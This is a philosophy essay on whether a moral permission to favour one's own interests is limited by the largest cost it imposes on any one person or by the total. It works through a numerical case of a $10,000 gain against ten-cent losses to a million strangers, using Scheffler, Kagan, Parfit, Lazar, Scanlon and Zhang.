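# Small costs to millions: is a permission to favour oneself limited by the largest individual cost or by the total?

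## The question and a basic case with numbers

A self-favouring permission is a moral permission to put one's own interests first even when another act would be better overall. Someone who spends a free Saturday playing the piano instead of helping at a food bank relies on this permission. The people who use the food bank would probably have gained more from her help than she gained from playing, but hardly anyone would say she acted wrongly. Philosophers call the permission an agent-centred prerogative, a term from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982).

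Few people think the permission is unlimited. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Derek Parfit (1978) suggests that perhaps a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but that he ought to save the stranger rather than his own umbrella. Each example involves only one other person's loss, so it is clear what to compare with the man's own. It is much less clear when millions of people each lose a tiny amount. We could then consider either the largest loss to any one of them or their total loss, and the total may be a million times larger.

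### Why most theories leave room for oneself

Consequentialism conflicts with this permission. It is the theory that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has better consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures consequences by the total well-being of everyone. On a strict reading, the pianist may play on Saturday only if nothing else she could do would bring about more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism* says that a strict utilitarian must give up her spare time and keep giving money to aid agencies until she endangers her own basic needs or her ability to earn.

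Consequentialists have a standard reply, which Scheffler quotes from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Looking after oneself often does the most good, because people know their own needs better than other people's and work harder when they work partly for themselves. Scheffler answers that this gives nobody a permission to do less than the most good. It is a prediction about which acts do the most good, and when it is wrong, the pianist has to go.

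Scheffler's own case for the permission starts from how people care about things. A pianist, for example, does not care about the piano in proportion to what her playing is worth to the world. A theory that requires her to give it time in that proportion separates her actions from her convictions, which is how Scheffler understands Bernard Williams's charge that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity. Scheffler concludes that a plausible morality would let people give their own projects more than an impartial share, up to some limit, or sacrifice those projects for the greater good if they chose. He adds that the familiar non-consequentialist theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, already contain some form of this permission.

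The permission belongs to the person whose interests are at stake. Parfit makes this point against John Taurek. If a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, it does not follow that a bystander, who would lose nothing either way, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, thinks that most philosophers take all this for granted. He examines three defences of the permission, including Scheffler's, and finds that each fails. A defence has to explain both why the pianist may keep her Saturday and why she may not keep her umbrella while a stranger dies for want of help. If nobody can compare the strength of her own reasons with the strength of other people's, nothing explains why she must ever help. If her own reasons simply outweigh theirs, it is hard to explain why she may make the sacrifice. Kagan ends by suggesting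 that the intuition itself may be mistaken. People who argue about where the permission ends do not accept that suggestion.

### The basic case

Suppose a person can do something that gains her $10,000, costs each of 1,000,000 strangers ten cents, and affects nobody else. The largest cost to any individual is ten cents, and her gain is 100,000 times that. But the total cost is $100,000, ten times her gain, so people taken together are $90,000 worse off if she goes ahead.

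The case assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. This lets dollars stand in for well-being, so the only question left is how to weigh many small costs against one large gain. The assumption is a simplification, since a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and many people would not notice losing ten cents.

Each person has a claim, meaning a moral reason for or against the act based on what she stands to gain or lose. The woman has a $10,000 claim in favour, and each stranger has a ten-cent claim against. There are three views on how far the strangers' claims limit her permission to favour herself.

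The **total-cost limit** is the view that her permission ends when the summed cost to everyone else is too great. It depends on aggregation, which means adding up different people's costs or benefits to reach a moral verdict. Here the total cost is $100,000, ten times her gain. A defender of this view need not be a strict utilitarian. Scheffler lets a person multiply the weight of her own interests by some factor, and someone who agrees with him will say that the act is permissible if that factor is at least ten and wrong if it is smaller.

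On the **largest-cost limit**, the permission ends only when some one person's cost is too great, however many people bear costs. The method behind it is pairwise comparison, which weighs one person's claim against one other person's and never adds claims together. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes it as comparing individuals in pairs and then choosing so as to minimise the loss to any one of them. Here each of the million comparisons sets the woman's $10,000 against a stranger's ten cents, so her claim wins every time. The best-known theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each person may object only on her own behalf, not on behalf of a group. A stranger may therefore complain about her own ten cents but not about the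 other 999,999 people's.

**Limited aggregation** is the view that smaller costs add up against a larger one only if each is large enough relative to it. Alex Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) starts from two judgments that many people share. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and we ought to save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Adding up all claims conflicts with the second judgment, and comparing claims only one against one conflicts with the first. On Voorhoeve's principle, as *On Limited Aggregation* describes it, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is to begin with. Claims are relevant, and so added up, only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. If a dollar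 matters equally to everyone, as we are assuming, how badly off people are makes no difference here. Ten cents is one hundred-thousandth of $10,000, and it is hard to imagine a defender of limited aggregation counting it.

So limited aggregation and the largest-cost limit give the same verdict in the basic case, but their verdicts differ when the same $100,000 total is divided among fewer people. Suppose that a gain of $10,000 cannot justify a cost of $100,000, whether one person bears it all or it is the total of smaller costs that are each large enough to count. Suppose also that a cost half the size of the gain is large enough to count.

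| Who bears the $100,000 | Total-cost limit | Largest-cost limit | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger loses all of it | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Twenty strangers lose $5,000 each | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| A million strangers lose ten cents each | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

The case of the twenty strangers is a problem for the largest-cost limit. Each of them loses less than the woman gains, so the limit permits her to favour herself, but doing so still seems shabby.

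### Does anyone suffer the sum?

Those who refuse to add up costs across people usually appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has her own life and that a gain in one life does not compensate for a loss in another. A visit to the dentist can be worth the pain because the same person has healthier teeth afterwards. John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as if society were one large person.

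C. S. Lewis made a related point in a passage that Parfit quotes. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, one may say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it is suffering 2x. Taurek similarly argued that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. Applied to the basic case, the argument is that each stranger has lost ten cents and none has lost $100,000, so the woman owes nobody an apology for more than a ten-cent loss.

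Parfit replies that people who add pains believe that many small ones may together be as bad as one great one, not that they are the same thing. Someone might decide that fifty headaches over her own life would be worse than a single migraine, and she would understand what she meant by "a greater sum of suffering". Adding up the small costs that fall on one person is called intrapersonal aggregation, and almost everyone accepts it. Parfit argues that the phrase "a greater sum of suffering" keeps its meaning when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people. He also asks why, if a sum of pain must be felt by one person to be real, it need not also be felt at one moment. If it had to be, no pain would be worse for lasting longer.

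This seems right, but it answers only the factual claim that there is no sum, which was never very promising in the basic case, since ten-cent losses can be added up. Parfit separates that claim from the moral claim that the losses of different people do not combine into a stronger objection than any one of them has. Scanlon's followers can rely on the moral claim alone, but it has a problem of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case, adapted from Taurek, in which a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one. Every swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown, so pairwise comparison by itself seems to end in a tie and a coin toss, though most people would say that the lifeguard should save the five.

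The aggregationist answers that each of the ten-cent costs is real and falls on someone who matters as much as the woman does, so ignoring all of them means ignoring a million people.

In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Richard Chappell (2025) goes further and argues that the slogan supports aggregation. To value people separately, he says, is to have a separate desire for each one's well-being, and separate desires add up. Someone who wants both a walk today and a good dessert tomorrow would rather have both than one. In the same way, someone who cares about each victim independently is more troubled by five deaths than by one. Chappell contrasts her with a man whose only moral wish is that the worst-off person be less badly off, and who stops caring about anyone's suffering once he finds somebody who suffers more.

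The contrast is effective against that man, but not everyone who accepts the largest-cost limit is like him. One can care about every one of the million strangers, and wish that none of them had lost anything, while denying that their losses together take away the woman's permission. Chappell's argument is mainly about what a good person would want, whereas the limit is about what a person may do. He expects the reply that other philosophers mean something different by separateness, for instance that trade-offs between lives are harder to justify than trade-offs within one. He thinks that claim is false, or at least far from obvious, but he does not deny that it is a different claim. Appealing to separateness is therefore not enough to settle whether the ten-cent losses add up.

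### Imposing a cost and failing to prevent one

In the basic case, the woman causes a million strangers to lose ten cents each. In a variant, the strangers are about to lose ten cents each through no act of hers, and she could prevent all the losses by spending $10,000 she has in the bank. She keeps the money. As in the basic case, she ends up $10,000 better off than she would otherwise have been, and the strangers end up $100,000 worse off in total.

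Many people would judge her more harshly in the first story. Kagan gives a sharper pair of examples. Most of us believe that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but nobody believes that a man may kill his rich uncle to inherit the same amount. If all that mattered were how the loss to others compares with the gain to oneself, refusing to pay and killing the uncle would be either both permissible or both wrong.

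Philosophers have long disputed whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, Blair (2015) explains that on the common view, a cost to oneself large enough to excuse allowing some harm may not be large enough to excuse doing it.

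Scheffler accepts a small part of this. Refraining from harm usually leaves a person free to do almost anything else, whereas helping may take up her whole day, so a demand to help is often heavier and a permission to favour oneself will more often release her from it. That explanation doesn't apply here, because refraining costs the woman $10,000 in the first story and helping costs her $10,000 in the second. Anyone who judges the two stories differently has to give some weight to the act of imposing costs, and for them a limit that looks about right for costs the woman fails to prevent may be far too generous for costs she imposes.

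### When one person's acts reach a million people

For most of history the basic case would have had little practical importance. Parfit (1984) observes in *Reasons and Persons* that until the twentieth century most people lived in small communities, where each person's acts could affect only a few others. In a village of two hundred, nobody can do great harm in total without noticeably harming someone, who will complain. Looking only for a person with a serious complaint was therefore a fairly safe way to tell whether an act was wrong. It stops being safe once an individual can have real but small effects on thousands or millions of people.

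Parfit's example is a commuter who drives to work when most others are driving too. Taking the car rather than the bus saves the driver some time but delays a hundred other people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. The total delay is 2,000 seconds in both cases, a little over half an hour, though each person loses very little. As the same total is spread over more people, the largest individual cost approaches zero. If the largest individual cost sets the limit, an act becomes easier to permit as its costs are spread more thinly, even if the total stays the same or grows.

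Parfit counts it as a mistake in moral arithmetic to ignore very small effects when they fall on very many people, and he offers two explanations of what is wrong with the driver's choice. The first is the total delay that this one driver causes. The second is that all the drivers together impose a great loss of time on everyone, themselves included. The second explanation does not apply to the woman in the basic case, because she acts alone and only once. The objection to her choice must therefore rest on the total cost to others, unless it is an objection to taking other people's money in any amount.

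## A permission limited by total cost: Scheffler's multiplier

Even if we agree that a person goes too far when the total cost to others is too great, it is hard to say how great that is. The best-known answer is Scheffler's, which depends on how many times more weight a person may give her own interests than other people's.

Scheffler first considers and rejects a cruder rule, which would require a person to do the most good half the time and leave her free to do anything the other half. He objects that this would split her into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist. In her free half, the woman in the basic case could impose her ten-cent cost on every person alive. Scheffler's multiplier instead gives her own interests extra weight in all her choices, and as long as that weight is finite, some total cost to others will be too high to permit.

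### The formula and the basic case

Under Scheffler's 1982 formula, a person may bring about a worse outcome if, for each better outcome open to her, the difference in overall value is at most M times what she would lose by choosing the better one instead. M is the extra weight she may give her own interests. If all her worse options fail this test, she must do what is best overall.

In the basic case, the outcome is better if she refrains. Refraining costs her the $10,000 she would have gained, and going ahead leaves people taken together $90,000 worse off. The act is therefore permissible only if M is at least 9.

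The same reasoning gives a limit on numbers. Let G be her gain, c the cost to each stranger and N the number of strangers. The shortfall is Nc − G and her sacrifice is G, so she may act when

Nc − G ≤ MG, or equivalently N ≤ (1 + M)G/c.

If M is 4, the limit is 5 × $10,000 ÷ $0.10, or 500,000 strangers. Together they lose $50,000, which is $40,000 more than she gains, or four times her sacrifice. The basic case has a million strangers, twice the limit.

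Kagan called the 1982 wording "rather garbled" and proposed what he thought Scheffler must have meant, that the loss to others may be up to M times the agent's gain. Scheffler uses much the same comparison in "Prerogatives without Restrictions", a 1992 essay that he revised for the 1994 edition of his book. This comparison gives a slightly different limit, N ≤ MG/c, because the agent's gain is subtracted in calculating the shortfall but not the loss to others. The basic case then needs an M of 10 instead of 9.

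| M | Strangers allowed if M limits the shortfall | Strangers allowed if M limits the loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| 9 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The choice makes no substantive difference, since an M of 9 in one wording gives the same permission as an M of 10 in the other. The calculations below use the shortfall. At 100,000 strangers, the total loss equals her gain, and a strict consequentialist would not let her impose the cost on any more people.

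The limit applies to the total cost, however it is divided. If M is 4, the woman may impose up to $50,000 on the strangers in total. That allows her to take ten cents each from 500,000 people, five cents each from a million, or one cent each from five million. A defender of the largest-cost limit will find this odd. At ten cents each, the 500,001st stranger loses no more than the others, yet his loss makes a permissible act wrong. The aggregationist can answer that some small addition has to cross any limit on a sum, and that the woman wrongs this stranger no more than she wrongs the rest.

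Her other options matter too, because the formula compares the act with every better outcome she could bring about. Suppose she could instead earn $9,000 at no cost to anyone. Giving up the $10,000 scheme for this would cost her only $1,000, but the scheme's outcome is $99,000 worse overall. M would have to be at least 99 to permit the scheme. Someone with a harmless alternative that is nearly as good for her may therefore impose only small costs on others.

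### Why a person may count herself for more

People care about their own plans out of proportion to those plans' impartial value. Scheffler calls this the independence of the personal point of view, and the pianist's attachment to her piano is an example.

A consequentialist can accept this as a fact about people. She can count how much it hurts someone to abandon a project, add that hurt to the other costs and benefits, and then require whatever lets the most people succeed in their plans. Scheffler calls this the maximization strategy. He objects that once the hurt has gone into the sum, the person's attachment to her project has no further bearing on what she may do. Under his own "liberation strategy", her attachment counts again when she decides. The 1 + M in the formula for the number of strangers reflects this, since her $10,000 counts once in the impartial sum and then up to M more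 times because it is hers.

She may also leave out the extra weight and choose the outcome that is best overall, so Scheffler avoids Kagan's difficulty about why a person may sacrifice herself.

Scheffler claims only that liberation is one rational response to the independence of the personal point of view. He grants that a consequentialist can have a different rational response, and that his argument does not fix the form of the permission or even rule out egoism, on which M would have no upper limit. Kagan thinks the argument is weaker than Scheffler allows. He accepts that people mostly do not act from an impartial standpoint, but asks why morality should respond by excusing them. He adds that if the aim is to give the personal point of view moral independence, only egoism does so fully, so a limited permission needs a further reason for the limit.

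That last criticism matters most here, because the question is where the permission ends. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Seth Lazar derives the permission and its limits from the same idea. If a person had to sacrifice her interests whenever that was best overall, she would be merely a site where value is realised, but people matter in themselves. Everyone is still a site where value is realised, however, so one person's interests must sometimes determine what others have to do. This explains why the strangers' losses put some limit on the woman's permission, but it does not determine whether M is 4 or 40.

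Scheffler leaves open the value of M and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses a factor of ten as an illustration, and also describes a version in which the factor rises with the stakes. In that version, a person might be allowed to avoid a headache only if enduring it would bring others a benefit less than five times as great, but she might be allowed to keep her legs or her life even if giving them up would bring others a benefit up to twenty or thirty times as great. M would then depend on what the woman needs the $10,000 for. It might be 3 if she wants a holiday and 25 if she needs an operation, so the limit would be 400,000 strangers or 2.6 million. If she would die without the money, and morality can never require her to give up her life, no number of ten-cent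 losses would make the act wrong.

### Extra weight for the worse off

All this assumes that a dollar lost by one person is as bad as a dollar lost by another. Scheffler instead favours a ranking of outcomes on which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, though without giving the worst off absolute priority.

Suppose the strangers are much poorer than the woman, so that each dollar they lose counts double. Their $100,000 loss has the weight of $200,000, the shortfall is $190,000, and M has to be at least 19. With M at 4, she may impose the cost on no more than 250,000 people. If she is poorer than the strangers, her gain counts for more in the ranking, and the shortfall shrinks.

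The extra weight also makes it matter how the loss is spread. A stranger who loses $100,000 may end up badly off, and each dollar he loses counts for more the worse off he becomes. Someone who loses ten cents is almost as well off as before. On Scheffler's ranking, one person's ruin can therefore be much worse than a million people each losing ten cents, as most of us think it is. But spreading the cost removes only the extra weight. The ten-cent losses still count at the ordinary rate and add up, so the permission is still limited by a total.

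### Harming others for gain

Kagan's main objection is that the formula depends on how much others lose, not on whether the agent causes the loss. He uses the examples of the stranger and the rich uncle to argue that if M is large enough to excuse keeping the $10,000, it is also large enough to excuse the murder.

The basic case raises the same problem without a murder. Suppose a life is worth $5 million to the person who has it. Someone who keeps her $10,000 and lets a stranger die then causes a shortfall of $4,990,000, so M must be at least 499 for this to be permitted. With that M, she may also impose a ten-cent cost on each of fifty million people, $5 million in total, to gain $10,000 for herself. Very few people who accept that she may keep her savings would accept that she may do this.

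Scheffler gives several replies, the first of which concerns the cost to the agent. It hurts more to give up money one has than to go without money one never had, and killing an uncle for $10,000 also brings such things as guilt, the loss of friends and the risk of prison. Not killing the uncle is therefore hardly a sacrifice, whereas paying to save the stranger is a real one, so an M that excuses refusing to pay need not excuse the murder.

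One worry is that the formula would then permit psychopaths to kill when decent people may not, because psychopaths could do it without distress. Scheffler answers that some of the penalties for killing are not psychological, and that a lack of qualms does not show that killing is in someone's interest. This may be an adequate answer for murder, but it helps little with small costs spread over many people. A person who costs each of a million strangers ten cents probably won't feel distressed, lose friends or go to prison. She might mind losing savings more than missing a gain, but that difference is much too small to reduce a factor of 499 to below 9.

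Scheffler also points to the cost to everyone else. A world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely kept their savings. The same holds for ten-cent costs, since if a million and one people each did once what the woman does, each would gain $10,000 and lose $100,000. But Scheffler admits that no single act has these consequences, and his formula applies to single acts. He suggests that we might instead assess the rule as a whole, weighing the advantages of a general ban on harming for gain against what the ban costs each agent. He does not work out how to do this weighing, and he allows that others might draw only a rule of thumb from the argument.

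Scheffler's last reply changes the permission itself. He calls the formula above the "pure-cost" version and offers a "no-harm" alternative, under which a person may give her own interests extra weight only if she does not harm others in pursuing a worse outcome. She may still harm someone when that has the best result overall, because he doubts that anyone has found a good rationale for forbidding it.

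In the basic case, the no-harm version removes the multiplier. If no more than 100,000 strangers lose ten cents each, their total loss is no greater than her gain, so the act is no worse than refraining and she may go ahead. With more strangers, the act makes things worse, and she must refrain if a ten-cent loss is a harm. With M at 4, the two versions therefore give different verdicts when there are between 100,000 and 500,000 strangers. They give the same verdict in the variant where the strangers are about to lose ten cents anyway and she could prevent it by spending $10,000. She harms nobody by keeping her money in that case, so on either version she may keep it if there are no more than 500,000 strangers.

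Scheffler once thought the no-harm version unstable. He believed that any reason for treating harm as worse than failing to help would also be a reason to forbid harm that has the best result, and he did not want to forbid that. By 1992 he had two possible counterexamples. One was that a general practice of harming for gain would have bad effects. The other was that a ban on harming is easier to teach, learn and obey than a duty to prevent harm, and fits our ordinary ideas of who is responsible for what. He thinks considerations like these help to decide which outcomes short of the best a person may bring about, without showing that harm with the best result is wrong. He claims only that such reasons could exist, which makes the no-harm version consistent but does not show that it is right.

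### Is a ten-cent cost a harm?

A ban on harming is easy to learn when a harm is something like a broken arm. It is much less clear whether the ban covers costs that are hardly noticeable. The woman might make her $10,000 in either of two ways. In one, she secretly mines cryptocurrency on a million strangers' computers, adding ten cents to each stranger's electricity bill. In the other, she runs delivery vans, and each of a million drivers loses ten cents' worth of time over the year to the extra traffic.

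The losses are equal, but only the computer owners can complain that she used something of theirs without asking. Scheffler notes that a fully worked-out no-harm version would also exclude acts such as lying and theft. The permission would then not cover the computer scheme if it did more harm than good, however little each person lost.

The delivery vans are a harder case. If every cost that one person imposes on another counts as a harm, then the woman must take her vans off the road as soon as the total delay is worth more than her profit, and Parfit's commuter must take the bus whenever driving takes more time from others than it saves him. People could then give extra weight to their own interests only when declining to help, not when acting in ways that leave others worse off. If small delays don't count as harms, the multiplier applies to them, and when M is 4 the woman may impose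 delays worth up to five times her gain. The no-harm version therefore needs a theory of which costs a person has a right not to bear. The permission would exclude a small cost that infringes such a right, but might cover a larger one that infringes no right.

Not everyone agrees that the infringement of a right puts an act out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions on whether a person's own interests can ever weigh against duties such as those not to kill or lie:

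- Her interests weigh against these duties in the same way as against the duty to help, but the duties are stronger. If the duty not to take people's electricity is five times as strong as the duty to prevent an equal loss, and M is 9, the woman may use 200,000 computers instead of a million.
- Her interests have no weight at all against such duties. She may not use even one stranger's computer for ten cents' worth of electricity, although she stands to gain $10,000.
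- Her interests weigh against some of these duties and not others. Some philosophers think that a person may divert a runaway trolley away from herself although it will kill a bystander, but may not throw the bystander in front of it. On a view like this, it might matter that the computer scheme makes use of its victims' property while the vans merely get in people's way.

The second position is attractive because it gives nobody a right to wrong others just by standing to gain enough. But it also implies that nobody could ever take ten cents' worth of someone else's electricity for a private purpose, however urgent, which is hard to believe. Those who hold the position must also explain why a person's interests count against a duty to help but not against a duty to leave people's things alone. The first position avoids both problems, but it implies that a large enough gain can excuse a theft.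 I think that implication is acceptable for very small infringements, though it becomes harder to accept as the number of victims grows.

### A test of reasonable cost

Lazar proposes a different rule in *Accommodating Options* (2019). An act is permissible if the agent has no morally better option at a reasonable cost to herself, or if it is morally worse than such options only because of costs that she herself bears. He traces the rule back to Scheffler, but it has no multiplier, and factors other than outcomes can also make one act morally better than another.

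This gives a simple answer to Kagan. Sparing the uncle is morally better than killing him, and forgoing an inheritance is a reasonable cost of not being a murderer. Paying $10,000 to save a stranger is also morally better than keeping the money, but someone who accepts a duty not to kill may consistently think that this is more than morality can demand. Lazar treats how much better an act is and how much an agent must give up to do it as separate questions, whereas Scheffler uses a multiplier to settle the second.

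The part of Lazar's rule about costs to oneself corrects an oddity in Scheffler's formula. Suppose only 50,000 strangers would lose ten cents each. They lose $5,000 in total and she gains $10,000, so going ahead is best overall. If she refrains, she brings about a worse outcome, and no amount of extra weight on her own interests can excuse her, because the better outcome would have cost her nothing. Strictly applied, the formula requires her to take the money. Lazar's rule lets her refrain, since refraining is worse only because of what she gives up.

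Lazar leaves open how to measure the cost to the agent. He imagines someone who can save five people from a burning building if she accepts moderate burns, and five more if she also accepts a few bruises. If we compare each option with all the others, she may stay outside or save all ten, but she may not save only five. If we compare each option with doing nothing, the burns may be too much to demand whether she saves five or ten, so saving only five may be permissible.

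The choice of measure matters a great deal in the basic case. Compared with doing nothing, refraining costs the woman nothing, because she would not have had the $10,000 anyway. So she must refrain once refraining is morally better. In the variant where she could prevent the strangers' losses, she would have to spend $10,000 she already has, which may be too much to demand. This measure therefore distinguishes imposing a cost from failing to prevent one without a special rule against harm. Its drawback is that it never counts a missed gain as a cost. The owner of the delivery vans would have to give up her business as soon as the delays slightly outweighed her profit, just as under the strictest reading of the no-harm version.

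If a missed gain does count, the question is whether $10,000 is a reasonable price for sparing a million people ten cents each. We cannot use Lazar's rule to answer that until we know how much better it is, morally, to spare them. Someone who adds up their losses will think it much better and will arrive at some limit on the total, though perhaps not one that a single multiplier can express. Someone who instead compares the woman's $10,000 with each stranger's ten cents separately may deny that refraining is morally better at all.

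## One man's pain and a television audience: Scanlon's contractualism

In the original form of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which he defended in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), only separate comparisons of this kind count. In his best-known example from the book, a man called Jones is trapped at a television station, where some of the equipment in the transmitter room has come down on his arm. It has crushed his hand and keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left and a great many viewers. Jones's injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will continue until they act.

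Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The distribution of numbers and the comprehensiveness of reasons*, expects most people to agree even if a hundred million are watching. Together, those viewers would lose 25 million hours of football, or more than 2,800 years, while the rescue would spare Jones at most an hour of pain.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that the judgment is so common. He could imagine a few Harvard philosophers acting immediately, but he thought that the example failed as an appeal to ordinary moral conviction. Munoz-Dardé herself describes a case that is a problem for the largest-cost limit. A disease kills one person in a hundred million in their mid-teens, and researchers would find a cure if they received all the money that now goes to education, the arts and the humanities. No pupil would lose as much as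 the dying teenager, so pairwise comparison favours closing the schools, but many of us would hesitate to do that. She grants that losing one's schooling is much worse than missing some football. The case therefore suggests that the size of the smaller losses matters too.

Non-contractualists can side with Jones too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, will say that the best rules require the rescuers to free him.

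### Reasonable rejection

On Scanlon's theory, someone who wants to reject a rule permitting an act must first consider how the rule would burden her, then how the alternatives would burden other people. If every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, a reasonable person withdraws her objection.

Suppose a rule lets rescuers wait until the match ends. Jones can object that it leaves him in agony for up to an hour. A viewer who prefers this rule to one that requires an immediate rescue can complain only about missing fifteen minutes of football. Her complaint is weaker than his, so she has to give it up. The same is true of every other viewer, so Jones's objection stands.

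The viewers cannot pool their complaints, because each may object only on her own behalf. Parfit named this requirement the individualist restriction. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, distinguishes two things that it rules out. A viewer may not include the other viewers' disappointment in her own complaint, and nobody else may add up the viewers' complaints for them.

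Suikkanen (2004) defends the restriction in *What We Owe to Many* by arguing, as C. S. Lewis did about toothaches, that nobody experiences the combined joy of billions of viewers. Parfit's reply to Lewis also applies here. Zhang does not use this argument, and accepts that sparing many people a minor harm may produce more well-being than saving one person from a great harm. Zhang denies only that the total decides what we ought to do.

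A person's reasons for rejecting a rule need not concern her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rule that assigns burdens by race. A person it burdens can reject it, even though a lottery would have put the same burden on someone else, because the rule treats her race as a ground for burdening her. This matters for the basic case because the strangers may object more to how they lose ten cents than to the loss itself.

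### The woman in place of Jones

In the basic case, the one person with a lot at stake is also the person who acts. The woman's $10,000 outweighs each stranger's ten cents, and more strangers would only mean more comparisons with the same result. On this reasoning, she could go ahead even if all of the roughly eight billion people alive lost ten cents each, about $800 million in total.

The theory gives people much less room to favour themselves when one other person has a lot to lose. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, which he derives by the same method, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. So the woman might have to give up a substantial sum to save one stranger's life, even though she is permitted to cost the human race $800 million to gain $10,000.

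Our judgment about Jones does little to support that permission, because he would escape agony while she would only become richer. Also, the rescuers who choose in his case have nothing to gain, whereas she chooses in her own favour and imposes the cost herself.

We can change one of these features at a time. Suppose that Jones can reach the switch and blacks out the match himself. He puts his own interests ahead of those of millions of viewers, and hardly anyone would blame him. Now suppose that he is unhurt, and that a gambler has offered him $10,000 to black out the match for fifteen minutes. Most people would think he should refuse. Yet pairwise comparison still favours him, since the $10,000 matters more to him than fifteen minutes of football matters to any viewer. So we may side with Jones against a hundred million people because he is in agony, and not because we think their losses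 never add up.

A contractualist could reply that the viewers have a further complaint against the unhurt Jones, who spoils their evening for profit. The strangers might make a similar complaint about the woman. But each person would have that complaint even if he were her only victim. If it is too weak to make the act wrong when she costs one stranger ten cents, it is also too weak when she costs a billion people ten cents each. Someone who thinks the act becomes wrong somewhere between one stranger and a billion therefore needs another explanation. Part of it may be that small costs add up for each person when many people act as she does, but in the basic case she acts alone and only once.

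### When the stakes are equal

Pairwise comparison has more trouble when each of the many stands to lose as much as the one, as in the lifeguard's choice between one swimmer and five. The same difficulty arises if the woman can gain $10,000 only by costing each of a thousand strangers $10,000. Her gain equals each stranger's loss whether there is one stranger or a thousand, so pairwise comparison does not explain why costing a thousand strangers that much is worse than costing one.

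In 1998 Scanlon offered a tie-breaking argument for such rescues. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or both B and C. If the rescuer may choose either option, C can complain that the decision is being made as if C were not there. The rescuer gives weight to A's life and to B's, and C's life matters just as much, so C's presence should break the tie.

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that C's claim is decisive only in combination with B's, so the argument relies on the claim of a group after all. Suikkanen thinks this objection fails. On his reading, the claims of A and B neutralise each other, which leaves C's as the only claim still to be met, and B survives by luck because saving C also saves B.

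Suikkanen accepts a different objection, which starts from Taurek's proposal to toss a coin when a rescuer can save either one person or two others. If the rescuer simply chooses whom to save, somebody can complain of certain death, but if the rescuer tosses a coin, nobody can complain of more than a fifty per cent risk. So if we look only for the option that minimises the largest individual complaint, we should toss the coin. Suikkanen thinks this is so plainly wrong that contractualists must find another argument for saving the two.

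Munoz-Dardé doubts that the tie-break argument proves anything to a person who isn't already convinced. She says that C's life does count, because it is part of the human need that moves the rescuer to act. Anyone who insists that the rescuer must decide differently when there are two people on one side is already assuming that numbers matter.

Zhang also objects that the argument does not show that the rescuer must save B and C outright, because a lottery weighted by numbers would let C's presence make a difference too. Zhang adds that the argument gives each person in the larger group the same complaint whether there are two of them or a billion, and that if several cases of paraplegia can tie with one death, we need a reason why enough headaches could not.

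### Counting people for each person's own reasons

Zhang's own solution keeps the individualist restriction but lets the rules themselves take numbers into account. The restriction limits the reasons for which people may accept or reject a rule, not what the rule may require. Individuals may therefore have strong reasons of their own to want a rule that sometimes requires us to count how many people are affected.

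Zhang's reason is that people have a claim to equal consideration. A rescuer who saves A instead of B and C treats A's life as important enough to justify losing two others. B's life is just as important, and saving B would mean losing only one life, since C would survive too. B can ask why the rescuer was willing to give up two lives for A but no more willing to give up one for B. Although the question refers to numbers, it is B's own complaint about how the rescuer values B's life. This complaint gets stronger as the larger group grows, which the tie-break could not explain.

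When the harms are unequal, Zhang requires that what we give up for each person not be out of proportion to what that person has at stake. Someone facing paraplegia has less at stake than someone facing death. But a rescuer undervalues each person facing paraplegia if she lets an enormous number of them become paraplegic to save one life, and would not give up one life to prevent any one of those cases.

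This does not extend to headaches, because some interests lose all their force in certain contexts. Zhang calls them disabled and gives the example of a stamp collector who could buy a rare stamp if his uncle died. The stamp gives him no reason at all to hasten the death. Likewise, someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table misunderstands what kind of value the painting has, not just how much. Zhang thinks that someone who lets a person die to prevent headaches makes the same mistake, so the headaches are excluded before any counting begins, however many there are.

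Zhang does not discuss cases like the woman's, but her gain probably could not disable the strangers' losses. A human life is valuable in a way that makes it inappropriate to weigh a headache against it, and $10,000 does not seem to be. A stranger who would rather keep his ten cents than see her get the money has not misunderstood what $10,000 is worth.

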